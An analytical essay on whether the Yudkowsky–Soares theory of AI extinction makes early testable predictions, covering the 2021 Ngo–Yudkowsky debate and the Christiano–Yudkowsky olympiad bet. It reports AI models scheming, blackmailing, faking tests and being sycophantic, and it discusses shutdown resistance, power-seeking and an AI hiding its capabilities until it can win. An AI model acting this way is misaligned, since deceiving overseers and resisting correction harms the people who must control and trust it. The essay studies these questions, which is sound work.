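# How far long-run theories of AI catastrophe constrain near-term predictions

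## The theory and what it would mean to test it early

The catastrophe theory is the argument that superhuman AI, built by methods like today's, would pursue goals of its own and kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have done most to develop it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents the argument to a general audience. In *The Problem*, an introduction MIRI published the same year, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

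If the theory's main prediction came true, nobody could score it. Anyone who wants to check the theory therefore has to ask what its believers should expect to see in the years before the catastrophe.

### Six links

The theory chains together several claims, which a person could accept or reject separately:

1. Very capable AI arrives, by some date.
2. Capability rises in jumps, or else smoothly.
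3. Capable systems pursue goals coherently.
4. Training does not give them the goals their developers intended.
5. Most goals lead to self-preservation and resource-seeking.
6. Humans lose the resulting conflict.

Link 2 has two possible branches, and which one occurs mainly affects how much warning people get. The other five links must all hold for the theory to be true. Someone who gave each of those five a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole theory 59%. Reaching MIRI's 90% requires about 98% on each. Only link 6 is entirely about the final outcome. The rest concern existing systems at least partly, but to very different degrees.

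On link 1, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, compares their position with that of Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb was six years away. MIRI, however, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if two decades passed without it. Progress towards that point is easy to observe. The supplement reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. But AI companies also forecast fast progress, and they do not expect to kill everyone, so evidence for link 1 is evidence that such AI is coming but does not indicate what its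 goals will be.

Link 2 matters because a sudden jump in capability would leave developers little chance to practice alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI holds that many alignment problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers must solve them on the first critical try. As a precedent for sudden change, MIRI cites the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to be a point of no return. The link can be partly tested early by plotting past capability gains, although the jump that matters might be the last one.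 It also limits how well the later links can be tested, because the more suddenly the danger appears, the less anyone can learn about it from earlier systems.

Link 3 needs two definitions. Consequentialism, in this literature, is a description of how an agent works and has nothing to do with the ethical doctrine: a consequentialist agent chooses its actions by the outcomes it predicts from them. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of goals. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the original apple. He may have predicted the result of every trade correctly, but no single ranking of fruit fits what he did. (Whether theorems about such cases imply anything for real AI systems is a dispute of its own.)

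Neither definition requires feelings. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as wanting something if it behaves as though it does, by steering reliably towards an outcome and adapting when circumstances change. Stockfish, the leading chess program, wants to win in this sense. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, to want things in the same sense, because long plans in a surprising world fail unless the system keeps steering back towards its target. MIRI therefore expects AI systems to look more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, and it cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as more tenacious than its predecessors. This makes link 3 a claim about a trend, so people can start checking it years before any superintelligence exists.

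Link 4 rests largely on an analogy. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, but developers never write in a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced humans, who like sugar and invented birth control. They argue that an AI will likewise acquire drives that match the intended goal in ordinary conditions and diverge from it in others. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay on the rival side, reports the opposite impression, that models just get better at following developer intent as developers apply more training pressure. Both views concern existing systems, so there is something to test here.

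Instrumental convergence, the idea behind link 5, is the claim that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review it as the Problem of Power-Seeking, which holds that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways in pursuit of their goals. MIRI's illustration is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in the way are obstacles, as a wall would be, and so is being switched off. Formal results of this kind exist for idealised agents, and a laboratory can test real models by giving them a chance to avoid shutdown. But MIRI also says that such behaviour may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people, and that a superintelligence would lie low until it could win. Both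 claims make the test results harder to interpret. If present models can also lie low, both the theory and its rival predict that they won't resist shutdown in a test.

That leaves link 6. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking every week. Whether we won or lost a struggle with a weaker system, we would learn little about how a struggle with a superintelligence would go. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that monitoring, tighter security and the presence of other AI systems might all stop a misaligned one. He may be right, but neither he nor MIRI offers an observation that could test this link early.

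### What an observation does to a theory

How far should an early observation move anyone? The usual answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if one theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Multiply the odds on the theory by that ratio and you have the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if the theory is true) / P(observation if the rival is true)

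Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to the theory and 50% to a single rival. Some event has a 30% chance of happening by a certain date if the theory is true, and a 5% chance if the rival is true. If the event happens, the ratio is 30/5, or 6, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the theory's probability rises to about 86%. If the date passes without the event, the ratio is 70/95, or about 0.74, and the theory's probability falls to about 42%. The event would support the theory even though it was unlikely under the theory, because it was much less likely under the rival.

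If the theory gives an event a 90% probability and the rival gives it 95%, then seeing the event happen lowers the theory's probability from 50% to about 49%. Thirteen independent events of this kind would halve the theory's odds. But thirteen pleasant conversations with the same chatbot are not independent, so they are closer to one observation than to thirteen.

The first pair of figures also illustrates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's probability today is the weighted average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. At even odds, the chance of the event is the average of 30% and 5%, which is 17.5%. So there is a 17.5% chance of gaining 35.7 percentage points and an 82.5% chance of losing 7.6. Multiplied by their chances, the gain and the loss each come to 6.25 points, so they cancel, as they would with any starting figures. If seeing an event would support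 a theory, then not seeing it must weaken the theory, though the loss can be much smaller than the gain, as it is here.

Link 4 shows how the rule applies in practice. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list embarrassing behaviour by AI models. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and left itself secret notes; Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on coding tasks; ChatGPT turned sycophantic after an update. They argue that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and not at all like what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. If so, good behaviour in the same tests has to count against alien drives, and they do not claim otherwise. They hold that an AI with odd drives and a truly benevolent AI would both be helpful in the typical case, and that the difference should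 show in edge cases. That puts everyday helpfulness in the 90-against-95 class.

This is a sensible way to set up a test, but the answer depends heavily on how one describes the event. On both views, some model will probably do something shocking in a contrived situation if enough people are looking, but it may not be likely on both that a particular model does so in a fifth of runs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say Claude is prominent on their list because only Anthropic sets up the relevant laboratory environments. The length of the list therefore partly reflects how hard Anthropic looked, and the likelihood ratio is smaller than the anecdotes suggest.

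### When the prediction fails

A general theory seldom yields a specific prediction without extra premises, called auxiliary assumptions. For the catastrophe theory, an important one is that today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the kind of agent the theory describes. If they are, links 3 and 5 imply that they should already pursue goals stubbornly and dislike being stopped. If that prediction fails, one can reject the theory, or keep it and reject the assumption.

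Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, takes the second course. Some people had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when people who had expected AI to be agentic would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that these are more or less the same fact. On this view, those models could not test what happens in systems that can pursue long-term goals.

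When a prediction fails, it is reasonable to put some of the blame on the premise that connected it to the theory, but not all of it. Suppose the prediction is that models will resist shutdown in some experiment. The probability of resistance is 80% if the theory and the premise are both true, and 10% if the theory is true without the premise or if the rival theory is true. Suppose also that the theory and its rival start at even odds, and that a believer in the theory is 50% sure of the premise. That believer should expect resistance with probability 45%. If the models don't resist, the probability of the theory falls from 50% to about 38%, and the probability of the premise, assuming the theory is true, falls from 50% to about 18%. If the believer had been only 10% sure of the premise, the theory would have fallen only to 48%, but resistance would also have raised it less, to 63% instead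 of 82%.

Blaming the assumption is legitimate if the doubt about it came before the result and discounts evidence for the theory as much as evidence against it. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are not sure language models are the shortest path there, and that they wrote their book to warn about superintelligence. They also call language models noisy evidence and caution against assuming that lessons from them will transfer. These doubts are reasonable, but they apply equally to evidence that favors the theory, such as the blackmail and the faked tests. *Foom & Doom 1* goes further and predicts that superintelligence will come from a different, "brain-like" kind of AI. On that view, the behavior of language models, good or bad, is very weak evidence about the theory.

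It also counts in a believer's favour if the revised position makes a new prediction that could turn out wrong. Soares's does, up to a point. He writes that it would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise" for AI to start succeeding at long tasks without showing more wanting. As models improve at long tasks, then, it becomes harder to explain an absence of wanting by saying that they can't yet do such tasks. The prediction is weak because "wanting" can mean different things. A commenter on the post objected that a model which proposes good plans for any goal named in its prompt will plan for a different goal if someone changes the prompt, whereas arguments about risk depend on wants that people cannot redirect. Soares calls his point almost tautological. To the extent that it is, no observation could refute it, but it also implies nothing about whether the model will resist being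 switched off.

### No early predictions, or the same ones

One complaint about the catastrophe theory is that it makes no early predictions. Another is that its early predictions are the same as its rival's. These complaints sound alike but call for different remedies.

If a theory makes no early predictions, nobody can estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and the years before the catastrophe count neither for nor against the theory. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the book does not argue for when superintelligence will come, what sort of system it will be, or what steps it would take to outwit people. In the book's terms, those are hard calls. The easy calls are about endpoints, such as predicting that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without being able to trace the molecules. That comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people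 are sure about the ice cube from having watched many others melt, and nobody has watched an earlier superintelligence. A theory that predicts only the endpoint might still be true, but Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are close to right in calling a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". The remedy is to ask believers which auxiliary assumptions they accept, since the theory and those assumptions together may yield early predictions.

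A theory that shares its early predictions with a rival is in a better position, because those predictions could turn out to be wrong. If the AI industry stalled for thirty years, for example, that would count against both Yudkowsky's view and the AI companies' view. But as long as events go as both sides expect, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and nobody has a reason to switch. The problem is the choice of event, and the solution is to look for one on which the two sides disagree.

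A tester would most like a novel prediction, meaning one made before anyone knows the result, about something that wasn't used to build the theory, and that would be much less likely on the rival view. In the comments on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one reader asked Soares for a prediction like this and offered his own forecast from the other side. He gave 70% to AI writing novels, by 1 December 2025, that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a book picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do it. Someone who agreed with Soares could accept the 70% but should find the 85% too high, so the two views differ only on the second part of the forecast, which no one knew how to score. Another commenter pointed out that nobody had said how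 to measure "tool-like", and a third thought that doing so would take substantial scientific progress.

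## The 2021 debate over what the theory of goal-directed agents predicts

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky what his account of goal-directed agents had correctly predicted before anyone knew the answer. Soares moderated the chatroom discussion, and several other researchers added comments. MIRI later published the logs almost unedited.

The argument was mainly about link 3, the claim that capable systems pursue goals coherently. Yudkowsky called such behavior consequentialism and drew on expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies how much it values each possible outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the largest total. He thought that any AI able to do really large things would have to work roughly like this. Ngo agreed that a high degree of consequentialism would be very dangerous,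 but he doubted that the idea was precise enough to support confident forecasts about AI.

### Self-improvement and the surprise of deep learning

Ngo began with recursive self-improvement, an abstraction he thought Yudkowsky had already trusted too much. The idea is that an AI good at designing AI could improve itself, then use its new abilities to improve itself again, until it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky had debated this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would gain ability so quickly. Over the following decade, deep learning became the dominant approach in the field. Researchers made large gains by training large neural networks with more and more computing power, but people were still the ones improving the systems.

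When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 14 September, Ngo said that the early writings had focused on a very powerful idea and neglected how messy such ideas become in the real world. Yudkowsky said that deep learning had shifted his views a lot, as had AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess. But he thought he had made a different mistake from the one Ngo described. He had looked for the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and missed a boring one. He compared this to a company that prepares to serve a million users but fails before it gets that far because it can't hire enough programmers, even though its ideas about serving a million users might have been fine. Likewise, he said, making progress on a problem by throwing ten thousand specialised chips at it did not refute self-improvement, but was another way to get powerful capabilities.

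Ngo thought the difference between a correct argument about the wrong subject and an incorrect argument was mainly semantic. He argued that anyone who uses self-improvement to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will happen first and make it matter less. If that premise is false, the argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure," and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

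Ngo then argued that getting from claims about consequentialism to human extinction requires the same kind of premise, that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. Learning that another surprising revolution in AI was coming would make this premise harder to believe, even for someone who didn't know what the revolution would be. Similarly, anyone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to AI risk.

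Yudkowsky answered that the two notions are very different and that consequentialism is "significantly simpler". Simplicity mattered to him because he thought a very simple pattern could generalise across weak similarities, a point he made a little later when he and Ngo discussed how human planning had carried over from our ancestors' environment to the modern one. If that is right, planning by predicted outcomes could turn up in minds built in very different ways, whereas self-improvement is one particular thing an AI might do. He accepted that another surprise might well come before general AI, but said that expecting a helpful one was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched. When Ngo pressed him for a number, he put the chance that such a "miracle" would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of one.

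He also disputed Ngo's account of what he had believed. He said he had always used self-improvement to explain how AI would go much further once it was capable enough, not how it would reach human-level generality. On this account, deep learning surprised him but did not contradict his claim, and nobody has yet tested whether a sufficiently smart AI outside human control would improve itself explosively.

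Ngo's argument is slightly stronger. A simpler idea has fewer ways to be wrong, but what failed after 2008 was the unstated premise that self-improvement was what to watch, and an idea's simplicity does not protect a premise of that kind. On the other hand, the surprise of the 2010s made AI more capable sooner, which is not reassuring, and Ngo gave no specific reason to expect the next surprise to concern goals. Together, these points justify a modest general discount. For someone already above 90%, nearly any general discount lowers the estimate.

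### The request for a successful prediction

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because the same brains that natural selection had trained to get around the savanna got people to the moon. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions that people had made with the theory and that had come true, rather than evidence in general.

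Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory makes few new predictions because most of what it implies is already common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. He imagined a sceptic objecting that everybody already knew about orgasms, and replied that no other theory of the mind specifically implies them, since organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. Expected utility, he said, likewise implies that people want some things more than others, that they think some outcomes likelier than others, and that someone who wants money and meets a regulation will look for a way around it. He claimed that his fears about AI rested on nothing more exotic than these implications.

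The comparison partly weakened his case. Ngo pointed out that evolutionary theory has also produced a range of novel predictions, and that many people have misapplied evolutionary psychology. Without advance predictions, it is hard to tell who has misapplied it. People who see a theory fit the known facts very well tend to overestimate how strongly those facts support it, and Ngo said falsifiable predictions were approximately the only reliable protection against this.

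Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major data points about general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and we have already seen both. He said people could either reason carefully about them or profess modesty and rely on some implicit theory instead. He also asked what distinctive forecast anyone could expect from an idea this simple, and whether addition or probability counted as a deep theory. Ngo said that both did, and that both had led to successful novel predictions. His example for probability was most applications of the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that expected utility should then get credit for every algorithm that uses it, including those for optimal stopping, the problem of when to quit searching and take what is on offer. He thought such credit was too easy to earn,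 and irrelevant to what would appear inside an advanced AI. Ngo called these examples better than nothing.

In the public discussion, a reader added a stronger example of the same type. Many reinforcement learning programs, including one that learned to play Atari games, use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to its immediate reward plus the best expected value of what can follow. Ngo found this helpful but wanted to think before saying how much it supported Yudkowsky. The example shows that engineers who set out to build an expected-utility agent can get a useful one. For the catastrophe theory to hold, training aimed at other things must also produce such agents, with goals that nobody chose.

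Yudkowsky said that if this were thermodynamics, he would tell Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and the conversation would be over. He claimed less about AI, comparing himself to a man lost in a forest without a map, who has a guess at which way is north and walks on without constantly reciting how unsure he is. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory implying they were lost mattered. Yudkowsky also gave a lucky escape less than a 10% chance, a very confident estimate that is hard to reconcile with his modesty.

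*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) reprints later written comments in which Ngo and Yudkowsky got closer to their real disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote that Newtonian gravity made a bold prediction about the existence of Neptune, and that Ngo was wrongly asking for a similar prediction from an idea more like arithmetic. In Yudkowsky's view, people should have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his calculus described, rather than asking him to prove the worth of calculus by showing them something valuable it had produced.

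Ngo replied that they first needed to ask whether the abstraction made sense at all. To him, Yudkowsky's claims about what followed from consequentialism were much like the investor George Soros's claims about what follows from "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets, because either idea might be too vague to predict anything. Ngo thought a full explanation of consequentialism would be best, but explaining it had proved difficult, so as a backup he asked for impressive advance predictions. He compared this to asking people to bet, which helps to separate real predictions from stories made up afterwards.

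### GPT-3 and the person who saw it coming

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, a case in which somebody did seem to have made a forecast. OpenAI's 2020 language model was much larger than its predecessors and could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. Ngo asked whether its abilities supported the gradualist view of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was debating Yudkowsky separately. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, one of the leaders of the GPT-3 work, which seemed close to Christiano's. His reason was that Amodei "seems to be the person who made something like an advance prediction about it".

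Yudkowsky's concession was limited. He still did not believe that developers could get a human-equivalent system by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training it on ten trillion samples. But he was now using Ngo's standard, which gives a view extra credit when someone who held it predicted the result beforehand. When Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about AI's abilities on the way to general intelligence, Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular. He said his model did not imply that he should know such things.

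In notes dated 25 September, Ngo argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on one continuous spectrum, and that the success of deep learning fits this view better than Yudkowsky's. He gave himself less credit for the argument because he was making it in hindsight, and had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

Yudkowsky read GPT-3 as evidence both that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that the model's task needed shallower thinking than he had expected. The second reading is sometimes right. Many people had thought that Go would need far deeper thought than chess, and it needed less than they supposed. But if any task that AI masters early can be reclassified as shallow, no early success can count against the theory. Naming the deep tasks in advance would solve this problem, and Yudkowsky did name one, the invention of nanotechnology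 (machines built to atomic precision).

### Whether past cases can stand in for forecasts

In the public discussion, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took Yudkowsky's side. He argued that some theories generalise to many new kinds of case, and that these theories share a pattern a practised person can recognise in advance. He apologised for not knowing a quick way to help others see the pattern, and recommended courses in physics and economics.

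Wentworth also made a prediction about bacteria without having seen any experiments on it. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B by one pathway and B back into A by another. If it runs both at once, it wastes energy, like the man who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with his original apple. Wentworth predicted that the cell would suppress one of the two pathways. More generally, he predicted that at any given time one can assign a value to every such chemical so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. If biologists found an exception, he expected it to serve some useful function that they had overlooked.

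A reader complained that this sounded like a theory that survives its own failed predictions. Wentworth answered that the fallback was falsifiable too. If biologists examined the exception and found nothing new, he said, that would be a very big strike against expected utility theory. He handled the auxiliary assumption well by saying beforehand what would count as failure. But anyone who thinks evolution selects against waste would expect something similar of bacteria, and a successful prediction would be weak evidence about whether a trained network resists people who try to redirect it.

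Ngo replied to the defenders that Yudkowsky should of course trust his own intuitions, but that he was asking what outsiders should believe if they had no time to absorb and check those intuitions. The reader who had complained about Wentworth's prediction thought Ngo had been asking all along why outsiders should take Yudkowsky's word for it.

A small calculation shows how an insider and an outsider can reasonably disagree here. Suppose that a true theory is certain to fit some fact, and that a false theory, strictly applied, has a 10% chance of fitting it. The likelihood ratio is then 10, whether the fact came to light before the theory or after it. That supports Yudkowsky. Now suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that, if the theory is false, it is also loose enough for its author to make it fit anything already known. That outsider should expect a false theory to "fit" the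 fact with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

and the ratio falls to about 1.8. More past cases hardly help. However many there are, the ratio never reaches 2, because an author who can stretch a theory over one known fact can stretch it over the rest. One successful forecast, specific enough that nobody could reinterpret it later, is worth the full 10.

So for this outsider, explaining many cases does not make up for missing forecasts, though it can for an insider who is sure, and right, that they apply the theory strictly. The outsider's ceiling would rise if the theory were stated exactly enough for others to see that it isn't loose, which was Ngo's first request. If the outsider's doubt fell from 50% to 5%, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 20. Yudkowsky did not fully grant the request because a correct account of how general AI works might help someone build it, and he did not want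 to win the argument with an incorrect one. That may justify what he withheld, but it does not reduce the outsider's doubt.

Another weakness of the past cases is that people who disagree about extinction can agree on all of them. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for a newsletter on alignment research, declared his "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major scary thing and that high-impact plans require it. As Shah and Yudkowsky record, he was still the more optimistic of the two, partly because he thought the reasoning might end up aimed at a good enough goal without much alignment effort. The moon landing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between Shah's view and Yudkowsky's. It supports link 3 but does not bear on link 4, which concerns the goals that training produces. Human beings are an awkward data point for link 4. One reader who shared most of Yudkowsky's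 intuitions could not see how he discounted the people who accept correction and do not care intensely about goals of their own.

### What a fair list would contain

When Ngo stopped asking about method and asked what would happen before the end, he got a fair number of answers. They need some care. At the head of the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, on 5 September, there is a request that people report what Yudkowsky said on a given occasion and not what they infer he believes. Several of his answers were guesses that he gave only because Ngo pressed him. The main ones were these:

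| What Yudkowsky expected in 2021 | How firmly | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|
| World output stays on its old trend until the end | "Very pleasantly surprised" by five years of AI in use that dramatically raises it, but no principle forbids this | Speed of progress, and regulation |
| AI kills everyone before self-driving cars go on the market | First "expect"; two months later "very tentatively guess" | Timing |
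| An AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the end | "Pretty fine" with it | Little, since Ngo also thought mathematics was within reach |
| No AI passes an unrestricted Turing test, posing successfully as a human, before the end | Stated flatly | Nearly the whole theory at once |
| The first AI able to make two strawberries identical down to their cells is of a world-ending kind | Offered as something he thought nobody could do safely first | Whether deep engineering requires dangerous planning |

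The first two predictions have little to do with goals. Yudkowsky thought that law and bureaucracy limit the economy more than technology does, so an AI that could design a vaccine in a day would change little. Someone who considered AI harmless could think the same. The guess about cars has failed as first worded, since companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities, but this is evidence against a short timeline and hardly any against consequentialism. The Turing test is more relevant, but an AI that could pass every version would have to be fully general, and by then it would be rather late to learn from the result.

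Soares proposed the best candidate for a fair test. In the 14 September conversation, he suggested that Yudkowsky was confident humanity won't spend long with systems between shallow pattern-memorisers and relentlessly goal-directed planners. Much of Ngo's hope lay in that intermediate period, when people could practise alignment and perhaps get useful help from AI. The two men therefore disagreed about something observable, but Yudkowsky would not say that a long intermediate period would refute the theory. "That's... allowed?" he wrote, and said he would have no right to complain if it happened.

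He made somewhat bolder predictions about science. In the later conversation he was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing correct science papers, and a little less sure that the same would hold for a GPT-5 with the same architecture and more training. He could not absolutely rule out that five years later, which is about now, people would get science papers out of shallow systems by some method. But if that happened, he would ask whether the system had learned something deep along the way. Good AI-written science would therefore not settle the matter by itself, because he could conclude either that science was shallow or that the system was not shallow after all.

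Testing the theory requires a separate sign of depth. He suggested one when he said that a system able to invent nanotechnology should also notice that the world contains humans, and notice itself. A fair list of the theory's predictions would therefore be conditional. Once AI systems do original engineering in fields where nobody can give them a billion practice examples, they should find ways around obstacles that their training never included. They should treat human restrictions as obstacles too, even when instructed not to. Their choices should also fit a single set of goals better as their abilities grow, which researchers have since tried to measure. If people could still redirect or stop AI systems at will after several years of the systems being capable of such engineering, that would count against the theory, unless its proponents could show by an independent test that the systems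 were only pretending.

The rival theory also needs a list of predictions, because a likelihood ratio requires a probability from each side. Yudkowsky reasonably complained that Ngo had not demanded detailed predictions from Christiano's essay on gradual progress. In his view, much of the essay was an explanation of why its theories need not fit even the known data on human evolution. Ngo began listing predictions in his notes eleven days later. He expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research, while remaining far less general than people had assumed such work would require.

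## The 2022 bet on the mathematical olympiad

Christiano made one definite prediction in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), his essay on gradual progress, which was that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. They argued about this in a chatroom on 14 September 2021, and MIRI published the log in the same series as the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

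They disagreed about link 2, whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. Each thought the other's view already fitted the world badly, so they should have found it easy to agree on a bet, but they found only one, and it took them until November.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Christiano argued that because developers compete to make AI useful and take the easiest improvements first, somebody will have built a slightly worse system that does nearly the same thing before anyone builds a very powerful one. If the final prototype could improve itself beyond human control in a day, a prototype from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done it first. He still imagined rapid change, with AI doubling the pace of the whole field's research, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On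 AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson made a similar argument in 2008, comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention gave people material for the next.

Christiano thought progress could jump when a large team entered a field that hardly anyone had invested in, and he explained DeepMind's success at Go this way. But he thought companies would have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it was close to transforming the world, leaving few easy wins for a newcomer.

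Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, but none has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each neutron releases 0.999 further neutrons on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. He said that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one able to hide everything would strike. He accepted that people could always find something smooth underlying such a change afterwards, but doubted that this would help anyone predict it.

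Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example in his essay by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people will try to make AI useful throughout its development. This is a good reason to expect AI to develop more smoothly than human intelligence did. It is a weaker reason to expect no jump at all, because the human case still shows, as Yudkowsky pointed out, that a small change in design can enormously widen a mind's abilities.

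### Bets that fell through

Christiano suggested betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and agreed that AI-driven growth on that scale would look like the start of the scenario Christiano expected. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended first, because Christiano would not count a year of ordinary growth against himself.

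Christiano and Yudkowsky tried narrower questions. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, would quickly reach a value somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might take "literally anything else but that". Christiano objected that he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if the product failed to make money, and that only big upward jumps would surprise him. They couldn't agree on how to measure a jump, because programmers might be slow to adopt a much better tool and competition might keep its earnings far below its value. Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the chip company, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. That forecast did badly, but Yudkowsky had made no opposing forecast, and Christiano had warned him that he could not claim the result later without one.

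Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky got somewhat further in a follow-up conversation. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trends. Yudkowsky feared that he and Christiano would extrapolate the same graphs and then argue over whose theory the graphs supported. He also thought that developers would aim at any published benchmark, so scores would stay on trend but become less meaningful.

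Yudkowsky hoped that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any economic boom might count in his favour. Christiano put the chance of a proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three, but later said that such a proof would not surprise him much. Yudkowsky was not sure that he would put the chance of a proof before the end of the world above 50%. He also named events that would count in Christiano's favour, such as a $10 trillion training run or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn even half that, and he expected nobody to spend $10 trillion on a single model until after humanity had faced the alignment problem.

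The most promising idea was to bet on how much a single innovation could improve performance. Christiano said he would be very surprised to see one, within a few years, that helped as much as quadrupling spending on computing. Yudkowsky expected larger gains to continue. This was a disagreement about the mechanism behind link 2, and a bet on it could have taught them something well before any catastrophe. But they would have had to agree on which fields were crowded enough to count, and companies seldom publish clean comparisons of training costs. Christiano had also just looked up the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and found that its inventors reported a gain of about a hundredfold on English–German translation, which he said counted against his own view.

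### The olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which secondary-school students have two days to prove six results, each worth seven points. In November 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether there was anything automated theorem provers should not be able to do within five years. Christiano named a gold medal at the olympiad, and soon put the chance of one by the end of 2025 below 4%. When a reader mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8%, Yudkowsky replied that his own estimate was at least 16%.

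Christiano then read ten years of past papers. He found that gold was easier to win than he remembered, because contestants could sometimes get it by solving four of the six problems. He thought a very impressive machine might win gold on two of the ten papers, and that four more were tough but possible. He raised his probability of an AI winning gold from 4% to 8%, and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

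In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final terms of Paul Christiano's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%, that an AI made before the contest could win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano decided to treat the 16% as exact. They staked their credit as forecasters, not money. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4% that an AI could solve the hardest problem under the same conditions, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. The hardest problem normally meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

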